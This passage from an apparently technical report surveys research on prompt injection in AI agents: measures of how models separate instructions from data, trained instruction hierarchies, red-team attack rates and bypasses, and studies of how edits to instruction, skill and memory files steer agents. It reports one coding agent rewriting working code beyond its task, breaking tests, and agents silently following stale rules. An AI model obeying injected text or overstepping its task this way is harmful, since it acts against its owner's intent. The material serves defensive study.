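Nobody can calculate this exactly, since a model has far too many possible outputs. The researchers therefore give each probe a "witness", a word that should appear in the output if the model obeys the probe and almost never otherwise. In one example, the task is to judge whether a text about a failed product launch is positive, negative or neutral. The probe is "Tell me what a group of crows is called", and the witness is "murder". If $y_i^I$ is the output with probe $i$ among the instructions, $y_i^D$ the output with it in the data, and $w_i$ the witness, the measured score is

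$$\widehat{\text{sep}}(g) = \frac{\#\{i : w_i \in y_i^I \text{ and } w_i \notin y_i^D\}}{\#\{i : w_i \in y_i^I\}}$$

Suppose someone tests the bicycle shop's agent on 200 emails, and it obeys the probe 160 times when the probe is in the owner's instructions. In 40 of those 160 cases, it ignores the same probe when the probe is in the email, so its separation score is 40/160, or 25%. The score excludes the 40 emails for which the agent didn't obey the probe in the instructions. The researchers also report a utility score, the share of probes that a model obeys in the instructions, which here is 160/200, or 80%.

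The separation score doesn't measure the quality of the answer. On the crow example, GPT-3.5 replied only "neutral" and passed, although most of the other models labeled the text negative.

### Scores from 2024

The dataset, called SEP, has 9,160 items. The researchers wrote 30 tasks by hand, used GPT-4 to expand them into 300 subtasks with suitable data, and combined these with 100 handwritten probes. None of the nine models they tested had a separate input for data, so they put the task in the system prompt and the data in the user's message. The table gives results for six of the models, in percent:

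| Model | Separation: plain | Best prompt | Fine-tuned | Utility: plain | Best prompt | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 20.8 | 95.3 | – | 83.3 | 96.6 | – |
| GPT-3.5 | 56.6 | 89.5 | – | 79.2 | 83.2 | – |
| Gemma-2B | 73.2 | 92.4 | 95.0 | 36.7 | 15.3 | 30.1 |
| Phi-3-mini | 13.3 | 30.8 | 97.0 | 84.8 | 86.2 | 69.2 |
| Llama-3 8B | 30.8 | 49.8 | 98.4 | 86.0 | 74.0 | 51.6 |
| Llama-2 7B | 44.3 | 62.6 | 93.3 | 83.3 | 59.7 | 16.5 |
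| Average of all seven open models | 37.5 | 52.6 | 95.5 | 67.8 | 62.3 | 50.0 |

The plain scores are low partly because the test put its data in the user's message, and developers train models to answer requests that appear there. Zverev and colleagues acknowledge this and tried several remedies.

For each model, the researchers picked the most effective of several prompts. GPT-4's prompt had labelled markers around the task and the data, and an instruction never to treat the data as instructions. This raised GPT-4's separation score by more than 70 points, though it still followed hundreds of probes in the data. GPT-4 may also have had an advantage because it was used to help write the test. Gemma-7B did not improve. Adding short strings of tokens to the input, chosen by a computer search to improve separation, raised the open models' average score by only 7 points.

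Fine-tuning, which means further training of a finished model, worked much better. Training the open models to prefer answers that ignored the probe raised average separation to 95.5%, but average utility fell from 67.8% to 50.0%. After fine-tuning, Llama-2 obeyed only 16.5% of the probes that were among its instructions, so its separation score of 93.3% is based on about a sixth of the items. An agent that ignores commands in email because it has become bad at following commands in general would be of little use to the shop.

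These models are now old, so their scores are mainly of historical interest. Larger or newer models in a family tended to be worse at separating instructions from data than smaller or older ones. Zverev and colleagues suggested that the less capable models had trouble doing two things at once and so left the probe unanswered. They conjectured that making models bigger would not solve the problem by itself.

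A high score also wouldn't be enough for the shop's owner. A question about crows has nothing to do with the task, so ignoring it is clearly right. But the line "Customers like to get a PDF invoice with every reply" is relevant to answering mail and isn't phrased as a command. A model with a perfect separation score could treat the line purely as information about customers and still attach invoices because of it.

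### ASIDE

A model converts each token into an embedding, a list of numbers that its layers then process. In an ordinary model, the word "send" has the same embedding in the owner's request as in a customer's email, so the model has to infer from context whether the word is part of an instruction or data. *ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) gives data tokens a different embedding by splitting the original into pairs of numbers and rotating each pair by 90 degrees, so that $(a, b)$ becomes $(-b, a)$.

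The rotation marks a word as data from the first layer onwards while preserving which word it is. It adds no parameters, so developers can add it to an existing model and fine-tune the model to use it. The researchers fine-tuned on about 52,000 ordinary examples of instructions and inputs, none of them attacks. A simple classifier that examined the model's internal state could then identify data tokens perfectly at the first layer, and it did better in later layers than it did with the other designs they tried.

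For comparison, they fine-tuned standard models on the same examples, with special markers around the data and a prompt explaining which part was which. The table shows four of the six models, in percent:

| Model | Separation: standard | ASIDE | Utility: standard | ASIDE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 68.7 | 81.0 | 38.8 | 39.1 |
| Llama 2 13B | 67.3 | 80.9 | 60.3 | 61.9 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 41.8 | 64.1 | 71.7 | 72.6 |
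| Qwen3 8B | 45.3 | 71.4 | 58.9 | 66.3 |

The other two models lost some utility. Llama 3.1 8B fell from 70.3% to 63.0%, and Mistral 7B, which had the largest gain in separation (44.1 points), fell from 45.0% to 25.3%. The researchers think Mistral's drop is an artefact of a brittle measure, because its answers did slightly better in a separate comparison of quality. They may be right, but the separation score is calculated on the same probes that make up the utility score.

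ASIDE also made prompt injection less successful. The average success rate fell from 14.7% to 4.9% on one benchmark of commands hidden in emails, web pages and other text, and from 45.6% to 28.1% on another.

These remaining successes show how ASIDE differs from the permission bit behind W^X, which the processor always enforces. The rotation reliably marks which tokens are data, but training determines how the later layers use that mark. The researchers identified a pattern of internal activity that normally accompanies instructions. In a standard Llama 3.1 model, 39% of the probe tokens in the data produced this pattern, and with ASIDE 15% still did. When the researchers restored the probes' ordinary embeddings, the model obeyed almost twice as many probes, so the rotation causes the improvement.

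*On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) argues that a model cannot fully separate instructions from data if it represents both in the same space. In a standard Llama 3.1 8B, the internal states for instructions and user text differed most in the early-middle layers, and the difference then shrank towards the output. This is only suggestive evidence for the argument, because a model might still be able to act on a small difference.

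### Who marks the agent's own notes

ASIDE needs the role of every token to be known before the model reads it, and the researchers leave this to whoever deploys the model. In their example, an email service marks the user's request as instructions and the emails as data, and no sender can change the marks. This meets two of the three conditions for command–data separation in *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries*, because a token's role depends on the channel it came through and an attacker cannot alter it. It does not meet the third, that data must never trigger a command.

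Marking customers' emails as data would suit the bicycle shop, but its `customer-notes.md` is harder to classify. The researchers suggest that a system with tools should mark whatever the tools return as data, which would include any file the agent opens. The agent would then be less likely to obey an attacker's command in the notes, but the notes are meant to influence replies. The model might still use Ms Hale's preference as information, or it might give it less weight, and tests with unrelated probes can't show which.

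The harness could instead mark the notes as instructions, since it loads them into every session to guide the agent. Then the line about "every reply", which the agent wrote, and any sentence the agent had copied from a customer's email would have the same mark as the owner's words.

An agent should follow an instruction file such as AGENTS.md when setting up a project but not when translating the file, so a fixed mark as instructions or data would be wrong in one of those cases. ASIDE could have more than two levels, with a different rotation for each, but its developers have not tested this. Somebody would still have to choose each file's level. That person would face the same decision as someone writing a logic/data policy, probably with little more to go on than the file's path.

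### Training on an order of priority

Another approach is to train a model to rank its sources. Wallace and colleagues proposed this in 2024 under the name "instruction hierarchy". In a recent version from OpenAI, Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, put system messages first, followed by developer messages, user messages and tool results. They define the ranking as a procedure. It starts with the set $B_0$ of all possible responses and goes through the sources in order of rank. If $C_i$ is the set of responses that source $i$ permits, then

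$$B_i = \begin{cases} B_{i-1} \cap C_i & \text{if some response satisfies both} \\ B_{i-1} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Suppose the shop's system prompt forbids giving out addresses. If a customer asks for a short reply, the agent can follow both instructions, so it writes a short reply without any addresses. If a web page then contains a request for the customer's address, the agent can't follow both the page and the system prompt, so it ignores the page.

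This procedure only resolves conflicts. The line about sending a PDF "with every reply" doesn't conflict with anything the owner has said, so a model that applied the procedure perfectly would follow it even if it came from the lowest-ranked source.

Guo and colleagues trained a small model, GPT-5-Mini, in a loop:

1. They start with a simple high-priority instruction, such as never to use a certain word, and a short program that can check whether a response complies.
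2. A second model, without safety guardrails, writes a lower-priority message meant to make the first model break the instruction. It tries its message out and revises it, up to a set number of times.
3. The first model responds to the final message, the program grades the responses, and training reinforces those that comply.

Some tasks only look forbidden, so that the model can't succeed by refusing everything. When the researchers left these tasks out, the model scored higher on resisting attacks but refused far more harmless requests.

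The trained model complied with the ranking in an average of 94.1% of cases across 16 benchmarks, up from 84.1%. On an internal set of prompt injections, its score rose from 44% to 100%. Its other abilities declined only slightly. Its score on difficult science questions stayed at 83%, while its win rate against an older OpenAI model in ordinary chat fell from 71% to 66%.

The researchers then hired 127 people to attack the models and revise their attempts as they went, with a bounty, usually $510, for each combination of model and type of task. The monitor in the last row is the same model run a second time to check the response:

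| Target | Average attempts per task | Success per attempt | Success per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Mini | 33 | 1.5% | 36.2% |
| After training | 52 | 0.4% | 11.7% |
| After training, with a monitor | 43 | 0.2% | 7.1% |

Training made the model much harder to attack. People still succeeded on 11.7% of tasks, despite a success rate of only 0.4% per attempt, because they kept trying. An automated attacker that the researchers trained against the finished model also improved steadily.

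Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) found in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* that models judge who wrote a text more by how it sounds than by its role marker. This may be one reason such training remains incomplete.

### Tests with tools and several sources

SEP and ASIDE involve a single exchange, without tools. *IH-Benchmark* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026) tested 32 model configurations on user requests that contradict the system prompt and on tool results containing commands that the user did not authorise. Some of the tool tests use simulated coding, retail and health support agents, which choose their own tool calls and can make changes that affect later steps. For instance, the retail agent might look up a product whose description contains a command.

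On average, the models put the system prompt above the user 84.6% of the time and the user above the tool 69.6% of the time. The differences between models were large:

| Model | System above user | User above tool |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 93.1% | 100.0% |
| GPT 5.4 | 98.3% | 97.2% |
| Grok 4.20 | 92.7% | 61.2% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 71.1% | 33.7% |
| Qwen 3 235B | 60.4% | 5.4% |

Opus 4.6's score is impressive because the tool tests contained 1,824 conflicts and each model went through them five times. McCauley and colleagues also use a stricter rule than OpenAI's formula. Under their rule, new instructions in a tool result have no authority, even if they are compatible with the user's task.

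The models resisted serious commands better than trivial ones. On average, they obeyed restrictions on disclosing information 80.3% of the time, but kept replies in the proper language and form only 49.8% of the time. One of their weakest results was against commands to append text to the reply. The shop's unwanted invoices are more like appended text than a leak of customer records.

Warnings in the system prompt helped some models but not others. A detailed warning about prompt injection raised Grok 4.20's score in the tool tests from 31.0% to 88.9%, while Qwen 3 235B's stayed at about 5%.

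Agents also receive instructions from several sources at once. *Position, Role or Label?* tested conflicting instructions from sources that included the user and a saved memory note. When the user's instruction and the note were in separate messages, the models often followed the later one. When both were in the same message, the models followed the first one between 72% and 95% of the time, depending on the model. An agent that adds corrections to the end of its notes might therefore follow the old line instead of the new one. The models mentioned a conflict in fewer than 3% of their replies, so the agent's owner would seldom learn of it.

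Stating the priorities explicitly did not reliably fix this either. In some trials of the same experiments, each line had a number, with a rule that lower numbers take priority. None of the 14 open models followed even two priority levels in at least 95% of usable replies. In *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested leading models on 853 coding and instruction-following tasks with up to 12 levels. The models were right only about 40% of the time.

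Long conversations have received less attention. *IHDec* (2026) proposes a way of choosing a model's output tokens that is meant to protect the ranking over several turns. IH-Benchmark, however, has only one user message per task. Researchers wrote the notes in *Position, Role or Label?*, whereas the shop's trouble began with a note that the agent wrote itself and read days later.

### The Trajectory Labs test

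The lowest published attack rates come from a July 2026 test of coding agents that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports the results to support making auto mode the default. In auto mode, a classifier reviews the agent's actions in place of the user.

Trajectory Labs used 72 scenarios in which text from an outside source tried to make an agent do something harmful and irreversible, such as leaking sensitive data or committing fraud. It ran each scenario ten times, which gives 720 attempts against each model in each mode:

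| Model | Program and safeguard | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 | Claude Code, auto mode | 0% |
| Anthropic's latest models, on average | Claude Code, permission checks bypassed | 0.09% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Codex, automatic review | 5.83% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Codex, full access | 19.03% |

The Claude models' resistance to attacks evidently came mostly from the models themselves, since attacks almost never worked even without the classifier. If the 0.09% is an average over the same three models, it amounts to two successes in 2,160 attempts. The automatic review made more difference for GPT-5.6 Sol.

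Anthropic paid for the test, which compares its products with a competitor's. As protection against bias, Anthropic did not see the scenarios beforehand, and both programs used the same browser connection, which Trajectory Labs built. But this connection left out the safeguards in each company's own browser extension, so the figures may overstate the risk to people who use the extensions. OpenAI also released a new version of its automatic review shortly before Anthropic published the results.

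The choice of attacks matters more for interpreting the zero. Trajectory Labs optimised them against Claude Opus 4.7, an older model that was not in the comparison. The test therefore doesn't show what would happen if an attacker could study Opus 5 in auto mode and adjust the attack until it worked, as the people OpenAI hired did with GPT-5-Mini.

With zero successes in 720 attempts, the true success rate for attacks of this kind could still be as high as about 0.4%, at 95% confidence, if all the attempts were independent. But the ten runs of each scenario are probably much alike, and counting only the 72 scenarios as independent raises the upper limit to about 4%.

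### Whether a low rate is enough

People routinely accept small risks from software, and an attack success rate near zero may well be good enough for many uses of an agent. A rate of 0.09% is a major success by David C's standard of reducing the likelihood and impact of attacks, however the model achieves it. An owner can combine a resistant model with limits on what the agent can do, so that the rare successful attack achieves little.

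But an average over a set of attacks doesn't describe what a determined attacker will experience. At a rate of 0.09%, an attacker who made 1,000 independent attempts would have about a 59% chance of succeeding at least once:

$$1 - (1 - 0.0009)^{1000} \approx 0.59$$

Attackers can also learn from failed attempts and reuse attacks that work. Repeated attempts do not make a parameterised query any easier to break. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) concludes that markers, role labels and warnings are useful engineering but "do not create a hard security boundary".

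Willison wrote of the Trajectory Labs results that he would love to believe Anthropic had solved the problem for Claude. Later that month, *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* (Willison, 2026) reported that the security researcher Johann Rehberger had found an attack on that model and mode. Rehberger says it works 80% of the time. The two results are compatible, because a model can resist all 72 scenarios in a test and still be vulnerable to one designed for it.

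The low average is fairly reassuring about hostile email for the bicycle shop, because few people will spend weeks tailoring an attack to such a business. A company whose agent can transfer money or publish software should expect someone to search for an attack that works, and should not rely only on the agent to resist it.

A low attack rate in the test is little evidence that a safeguard would stop the agent from following the line in the shop's notes. The test used attacks meant to cause theft, fraud and similar harm, and a safeguard designed to stop those would probably let the agent follow a recommendation in its own notes to attach an invoice.

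## Experiments in which editing a text file changed what an agent did

In prompt injection tests, an attacker writes the text that steers the agent, but most changes to an agent's files come from people, or the agent itself, trying to make it work better. Several 2026 studies measured the effects of such changes by altering the text while keeping the model and tasks the same. In one, adding a single sentence reversed most of the agents' choices. In others, the new text had no detectable effect.

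### One sentence in an instruction file

Instruction files such as CLAUDE.md and AGENTS.md go out of date. A team might switch its code from `print` to a logging system but leave a line in the file that requires `print`. The file then conflicts with the code. In *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, Xu and Wu (2026) measured which of the two agents follow.

The experiment used 40 small Python projects, each with working code, passing tests, an instruction file and a request for a new feature. To add the feature, an agent had to make four or five choices, each between two conventions, such as two ways to report messages or store amounts of money. The existing code always used one convention and the instruction file required the other. For each kind of choice, the convention that the file required in some projects was the one that the code used in others, so a model's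 own preference for logging, for example, could not explain the results.

Xu and Wu gave the projects to Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 5.5, and to OpenAI's Codex CLI, running GPT-6 Sol. In half of the 320 runs, they added a sentence to the user's personal instruction file, which both tools load together with the project's file. The sentence instructed the agent to "follow the conventions used in the existing code" when documentation and code disagree, and to list the disagreements in its reply.

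| | Claude Code, without the sentence | Claude Code, with it | Codex CLI, without the sentence | Codex CLI, with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choices that matched the existing code | 7.5% | 94.4% | 0.8% | 88.3% |
| Runs that reported the conflict | 79 of 80 | 80 of 80 | 2 of 80 | 80 of 80 |
| Runs that rewrote existing code | 0 | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| Runs that passed the tests | 80 of 80 | 80 of 80 | 63 of 80 | 80 of 80 |

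Without the sentence, 90.1% of all choices matched the outdated file (86.4% for Claude Code and 93.9% for Codex CLI). With it, 91.4% matched the code, a rise of 87.2 percentage points.

Claude Code noticed the conflict almost every time and usually followed the file anyway. In one reply, it listed modules that "go against CLAUDE.md", as if the working code were at fault. Codex CLI rarely mentioned the conflict. In 20 runs it also rewrote existing code to match AGENTS.md, removing a median of 198 lines. Xu and Wu then restored the projects' original tests, which failed in 17 of those 20 runs. In one project, the agent had replaced a definition called `Column` with text constants, so the tests could no longer import it.

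Xu and Wu attribute these results to the way models rank their sources. The harness delivers the instruction file as an instruction, while the code arrives as tool output, which models learn to rank lower. The results fit this explanation but don't rule out others, because the experiment never changed how the file reached the model. The added sentence also both gave the code priority and asked for a list of conflicts, and looking for conflicts may itself have made Codex CLI more careful.

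In either case, an edit to one file changed how the agents used text in other files. The agents had read the existing code as information about the project, but with the sentence they treated it as a standard to follow.

An approval gate for edits to instruction files can't catch a line that goes stale. The line is accurate when written, and a reviewer would be right to approve it, but its effect changes when someone later edits the code. Xu and Wu cite a survey of 441 company repositories in which 73.8% of AI configuration files had never changed since they were added.

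### Revised skills

The researchers in that experiment wrote the sentence themselves. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Skill Evolution*, instead tested edits that maintainers had made to real skills. They reconstructed the histories of 3,159 skills and looked for revisions that added a rule naming a particular command, file or identifier. For instance, one revision to a note-taking skill added a requirement to read an index of projects. For each rule, a language model wrote a realistic request that needed the rule but did not mention it.

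The main experiment used 80 of these rules. Four agents worked on each task in a sandbox, with the old version of the skill, the new version, or only the skill's name and description. An agent passed if it took the action that the new rule required, such as running the command, regardless of what it wrote in its reply.

| Model | Name and description only | Old version | New version | Change from old to new |
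|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5-9B | 32% | 42% | 58% | +16 points |
| Qwen 3.5-27B | 40% | 42% | 62% | +20 points |
| Devstral Small | 34% | 44% | 80% | +36 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 49% | 62% | 81% | +19 points |

The average rise was 23 percentage points. Some of the old versions mentioned files that no longer existed, which might have made the new ones look better than they were. But on the 62 tasks without that problem, the rise was still 22 points.

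The quality of the work improved less clearly. People judged the results of three agents without knowing which model or version had produced them. The share they considered correct rose by 10 percentage points on average. The increase was 13 points for the two Qwen models and 6 points for Claude Sonnet 4.5, though the 6-point increase could be due to chance.

Wang and colleagues also tested how much of the effect comes from the rule itself, using models that gave a single answer without tools. Adding only the line with the new rule to the old skill produced about two thirds of the full effect, and adding unrelated text of the same length produced none that they could detect. Removing a rule made eight models follow it 27 to 33 points less often.

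Models also applied new rules to requests that did not need them. On 260 such requests, six models used the rule's command or file name 2 to 6 points more often with the new version of the skill. The bicycle shop's line about sending a PDF "with every reply" has a similar but larger effect.

The size of an effect also depends on the harness. Many products show the agent only a skill's name and description, and the agent decides whether to open the rest. When Wang and colleagues tested the agents this way, the average rise was 12 points instead of 23. A reviewer who saw only the edited text could not tell which rise to expect.

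### The edits people make to skills

Wang and colleagues chose rules that a program could check. In *From Registry to Repository*, Gao, Baltes and colleagues (2026) looked at edits of every kind, reading the changes that projects had made to 444 skills and sorting them by hand. Projects had copied 188 of the skills from a public registry. The other 256 had no identified source in the registry, and the researchers treat them as locally written.

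| Kind of change | Copied skills | Locally written skills |
|---|---|---|
| Steps, tools and outputs | 56.9% | 61.6% |
| Constraints and recommendations | 30.9% | 39.6% |
| Knowledge, references and bundled files | 46.3% | 50.2% |
| Metadata, such as when to use the skill | 40.4% | 43.1% |
| Compatibility with new names, versions or platforms | 26.6% | 26.7% |
| Layout and wording | 55.9% | 30.6% |

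Edits meant to change the agent's behaviour (the first two rows) are common in both groups. Edits to knowledge are almost as common as edits to the steps, and they can affect behaviour too. For example, one project added a note to a chat skill explaining why it used a particular software library directly. An agent that reads the note may well choose the same library for another task.

The percentages add up to more than 100 because most skills changed in several ways, so they do not show how many skills changed only in layout or wording. Gao and colleagues also sampled equal numbers of small and large changes, so the percentages apply to their sample and not to skills in general.

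Wang and colleagues give a rough estimate for a larger set of 2,608 revisions. They used a program to sort the edited lines by their Markdown form, and found that 55% of the revisions added or deleted a rule or a numbered step, while 14% changed only ordinary prose. But the program recognised only 18% of the lines that a person judged to contain strict rules, and 19% of those with conditional ones. Many rules are evidently not written in a form the program can detect. The shop's line isn't either, so some of the revisions counted as changing only prose probably changed behaviour.

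Some skills contain approval rules. In a separate sample of 180 skills, Gao and colleagues found that 63% had guidance on dealing with the user. This guidance often required the user's consent before an important step, such as merging a code change. If nothing in the harness enforces that requirement, deleting one line of Markdown removes it. Maintainers changed this kind of guidance in fewer than 2% of the 444 skills.

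Skills also tend to grow. In the locally written ones, additions outnumbered removals by about six to one. An agent that follows such a skill must reconcile more and more lines, and each new line may affect how it applies the old ones.

### Memory files

People write most skills, but agents write their own notes. Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026) describe the experiment most like the bicycle shop's case in *Is this machine playing?* They put 13 agents based on Claude Opus 4.7 on separate copies of a simulated island with hills, blocks and a rock, and gave them no task. Each agent stayed for 30 hours, and the harness cleared its context every hour but kept its files.

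Afterwards, the researchers set the agents four building and throwing tasks and compared them with 13 agents whose memory files were empty. The experienced agents generally did better. For example, they got an average of 10.3 objects onto the island's highest point, compared with 3.5 for the agents with empty files. Both groups used the same model, so the advantage came from the files.

Cloos and colleagues then edited the files of three agents. They deleted every mention of one piece of knowledge and ran the edited and unedited agents five times on each task:

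- One agent had learned that throwing the rock hard enough produces extra blocks. Without that knowledge, it built an average of two towers instead of six, while its scores on the other tasks did not change.
- Another had noted that it could not stack blocks reliably by placing them and should throw them instead. This was false, and the agent built taller towers after the researchers deleted it.
- A third had discovered that a block flies higher if the agent throws it in mid-jump. After the deletion, it needed 19 minutes instead of 60 seconds to land a block on the highest point from below. But it got more objects up there in another task, probably because it went back to carrying them.

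The false note resembles the line in the shop's file. The agent wrote the note in good faith, it reads like a fact about the world, and it made later sessions worse. Neither one contains anything that a filter for malicious text is designed to stop. The effect sizes are uncertain because the experiment used only three agents and five runs per task.

*Coding Agent Memory Post-training* (2026) reports a larger test of the same kind, with agents trained to use memory files for long tasks. The researchers copied each agent's state when the harness first replaced its context, then changed only the memory. Erasing the notes reduced the average success rate by 14.1 points, and substituting notes from a different task reduced it by 11.5. The drop from erasing notes was largest in an environment called Shop, at 29.4 points.

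### How the sorting rules would treat these edits

People or test programs made most of the edits in these studies, so an approval gate for agents would not have applied to them. An agent could have proposed the same edits, however. The sorting rules in Every's guide and NanoClaw's documentation would have treated them as follows:

| Edit | File type, as in `isCodeFile` | Location, as in Every's list | Capability gained, as in NanoClaw |
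|---|---|---|---|
| The sentence in the user's instruction file | Goes through | Needs approval if the developer counts the file as part of the system prompt | Goes through as a standing instruction |
| A new rule in a skill | Goes through | Depends on the folder | Goes through if the skill is a workspace file |
| Corrected spelling in a skill | Goes through | Depends on the folder | Goes through if the skill is a workspace file |
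| A deletion from a memory file | Goes through | Goes through in `data/` | Goes through |
| Codex CLI's changes to working code | Needs approval | Needs approval if the code is in a listed folder | Goes through if the code is in the workspace |

The rule based on file type works in one important case. Xu and Wu had the agents' edits approved automatically, but a gate on code files would have held all 20 of Codex CLI's rewrites for review. A reviewer who saw a request for a small feature lead the agent to remove some 200 lines would probably have asked why. Gating code is therefore worthwhile even when the problem starts in a text file, because the agent may have to edit code to do the damage. However, the gate would have left the stale line in the text file, and the next session would have started with it.

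None of the rules distinguishes a new requirement in a skill from a spelling correction in the same file. If the skill were a typed function, as in LACUNA, the file-type rule would hold both edits for approval instead of letting both through, even though their effects on the agent would be the same.

NanoClaw's rules let through almost all the edits in the table, because none of them gave an agent a new tool or access to another system.

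### Text that changed little

It would be wrong to conclude that every text edit needs a reviewer. Many have no measurable effect. Wang and colleagues tested each new rule on 16 open models and found no change in about one combination of rule and model in five, although the prompt had grown. They looked more closely at 55 rules that had this result with at least half of the models. The models already did what 27 of them required, and ignored the other 28 whether or not the skill contained them. Revisions that altered only prose or examples raised compliance with a skill's existing rules by just 1.7 points. (That test did not look for other changes in behaviour.)

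Wang and colleagues estimate that about a quarter of later changes to the relevant files needed the new rule. If the rule has no effect on the other changes, the average rise of 23 points in the sandbox would shrink to about 6 points in everyday work.

Memory can also make little difference to results. In *One Run Is Not Enough*, Renor (2026) tested a small coding agent. Whenever the harness shortened the conversation, it reminded the agent of its last finding. The agent solved 47 of 98 tasks with the reminder and 48 without it. *REM* (2026) reports similarly small differences for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 99 coding tasks. Without memory, the agent solved 23 to 26 tasks in each of three rounds. It solved 23 with a wrong summary and 26 to 29 with the paper's own memory system.

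An agent's behaviour can change even when its success rate stays the same. In another condition in *REM*, the agent, given a record of previous work, solved 24 tasks, about as many as without memory, but took an average of 50 turns per task instead of 70. The researchers ran this condition only once, so the difference is tentative. Both success rate and behaviour can matter to someone approving edits, because the shop's agent might answer every customer's question correctly and still attach an unwanted invoice.

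Sometimes an agent does not read the text. In an experiment from *Delivery, Not Storage* (2026), a coding agent had four relevant notes in a memory store, and the tools and guidance to use them, but it worked for 114 turns without opening the store. When the harness put an index of the notes or their content into the context, agents used the notes within seconds. A line in the shop's notes, which the harness always loads, is therefore much more likely to have an effect than the same line in a file the agent has to look for.

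Edits that change an agent's actions can be helpful. Most of the skill revisions were improvements, and Xu and Wu's sentence stopped an agent from breaking working code. *COUNTERMEM* (2026) measured change and harm separately by giving agents corrections saved from earlier tasks. Corrections that suited the situation changed an average of 0.29 actions each, including 0.03 harmful changes. Corrections that the researchers had shuffled between situations changed fewer actions, 0.21 each, but 0.17 of these changes were harmful. A gate that held edits in proportion to how much they changed an agent's actions would have held the suitable corrections more often than the shuffled ones.

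*The Compliance Trap* (2026) examines how a note can lead to harm. The researchers insert a helpful, misleading or unrelated passage and check whether the agent's action changes, whether the change lasts as the agent sees more of its surroundings, and whether the agent corrects a harmful change. The island's inhabitants, which Cloos and colleagues call Eko agents, sometimes made such corrections. One had recorded that it could not place the rock, but later tried again at another height and succeeded.

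### Testing an edit before and after

These experiments support the narrow conclusion that running an agent with the old text and the new text, then comparing the results, can show what an edit does. The file's type does not show this. The comparison takes some care, mainly because an agent's behavior varies between runs.

Renor ran 48 of the tasks twice without any reminder, and the outcome changed in nine of them. Random variation this large can easily be mistaken for an effect. The reminder appeared to help on the first 48 tasks, where the agent solved 29 with it and 25 without it, but not on another 50, where the agent solved 18 with it and 23 without it. Renor calculated that a test on 48 tasks could reliably detect only a difference of about 18 points or more.

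The remedy is to include a comparison in which nothing changes. Jiang, Keceli and colleagues (2026), in *AskALCF*, did this for an assistant that answers questions from users of the supercomputers at Argonne National Laboratory in the United States. The assistant too often asked the user a question when it already had enough information to answer. The researchers revised its prompt and put the same 288 questions to it three times with each of two models:

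| Model | Old prompt | Old prompt again | New prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 145 clarifying questions | 128 | 101 |
| GPT-5.6 | 69 clarifying questions | 68 | 37 |

With Claude Opus 4.8, 44 questions disappeared after the edit, but 17 of them also disappeared when the researchers reran the old prompt, which leaves 27 that can be credited to the edit. The researchers also counted the opposite mistake, answering without a necessary detail, which a test of only the intended improvement would have missed. These cases rose from 4 to 9 with one model and from 17 to 24 with the other.

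Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test a neutral replacement prompt, so part of the effect could come from any change to the prompt. They did include a similar control when they added a page of documentation about AI coding tools to the assistant's context. The assistant's use of the relevant facts rose from 0.070 to 0.202 on a scale from 0 to 1 with that page, but was 0.060 with an unrelated page of the same size.

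A test of the bicycle shop's notes, using old mail, should also include a repeat run with nothing changed. The harness would run the agent on 100 emails twice with the old notes and once with the new. Suppose the agent attached invoices to 30 and 32 replies with the old notes, and to all 100 with the line about "every reply". The owner could see the difference without statistics and decide whether to accept it. The line about Ms Hale would probably change only the replies to her, so the test would distinguish two lines that the sorting rules treat alike.

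An automatic check could also reduce the number of approval requests. The harness could run the agent on the same emails twice with the old notes and once with the new ones. If the replies with the new notes differed from the old replies no more than the two sets of old replies differed from each other, the harness could save the note without asking the owner. Otherwise, it would ask. Each test of 100 emails would take 300 runs of the agent, so the shop would do better to test a day's notes together than to test each line as the agent writes it.

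The test covers only the emails in it. If a line affects one email in a hundred, a random sample of 100 has about a 37% chance of containing none of them:

$$0.99^{100} \approx 0.37$$

Wang and colleagues avoided this problem by generating requests to fit each rule, but they knew which rule they were testing. The owner would have to think of situations in which a note might matter, and would probably miss the ones that cause trouble.

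A passing result also may not hold after the model or the file's surroundings change. The same revision raised the rate of the required action by 16 points with one model and by 36 with another, so the owner would have to repeat the test after changing the model. A note that is harmless today may cause problems when combined with one that the agent writes next week. As the stale instruction files show, even unedited text can start to cause problems when its surroundings change.

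## Write protection for the files that agents load

Most coding agents rely on write protection for a fixed set of files, chosen by location, regardless of what a proposed edit contains. This takes fewer resources than test runs and works well for files that control a known program, such as the agent's own settings. But it can't identify which of the other files an agent reads will influence what the agent does.

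Developers of coding agents usually protect certain settings files but let the agent edit a project's source code freely, since writing code is its job. The protected files are therefore not the ones on Every's list, which starts with source code.

### Claude Code's protected paths

Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* lists the paths that Claude Code treats specially. In September 2026 they included:

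- Git's internal records and settings, such as `.git` and `.gitconfig`
- shell start-up files, such as `.bashrc` and `.zshrc`
- files that control what happens when someone builds a project, installs a package or commits a change, such as `.husky`, `.npmrc` and `.pre-commit-config.yaml`
- settings for code editors and development containers, such as `.vscode` and `.devcontainer`
- Claude Code's own settings, in `.claude` and `.claude.json`, and its list of tool servers, `.mcp.json`

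Anthropic says the write protection is meant to prevent "accidental corruption of repository state and Claude's own configuration", which describes protection against mistakes as much as against attackers.

Many of these files look like data (an `.npmrc` file is a short list of settings), but a known program acts on each of them at a predictable moment. The shell runs `.bashrc` when the user opens a terminal, and Claude Code reads its settings to determine whether to ask for permission. An edit can therefore have effects long after the agent has finished its task. Knowing the path of such a file is enough to tell a good deal about what an edit to it could do.

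What happens when the agent tries to write to a protected path depends on the permission mode, which the user selects:

| Mode | Ordinary edit in the project | Write to a protected path |
|---|---|---|
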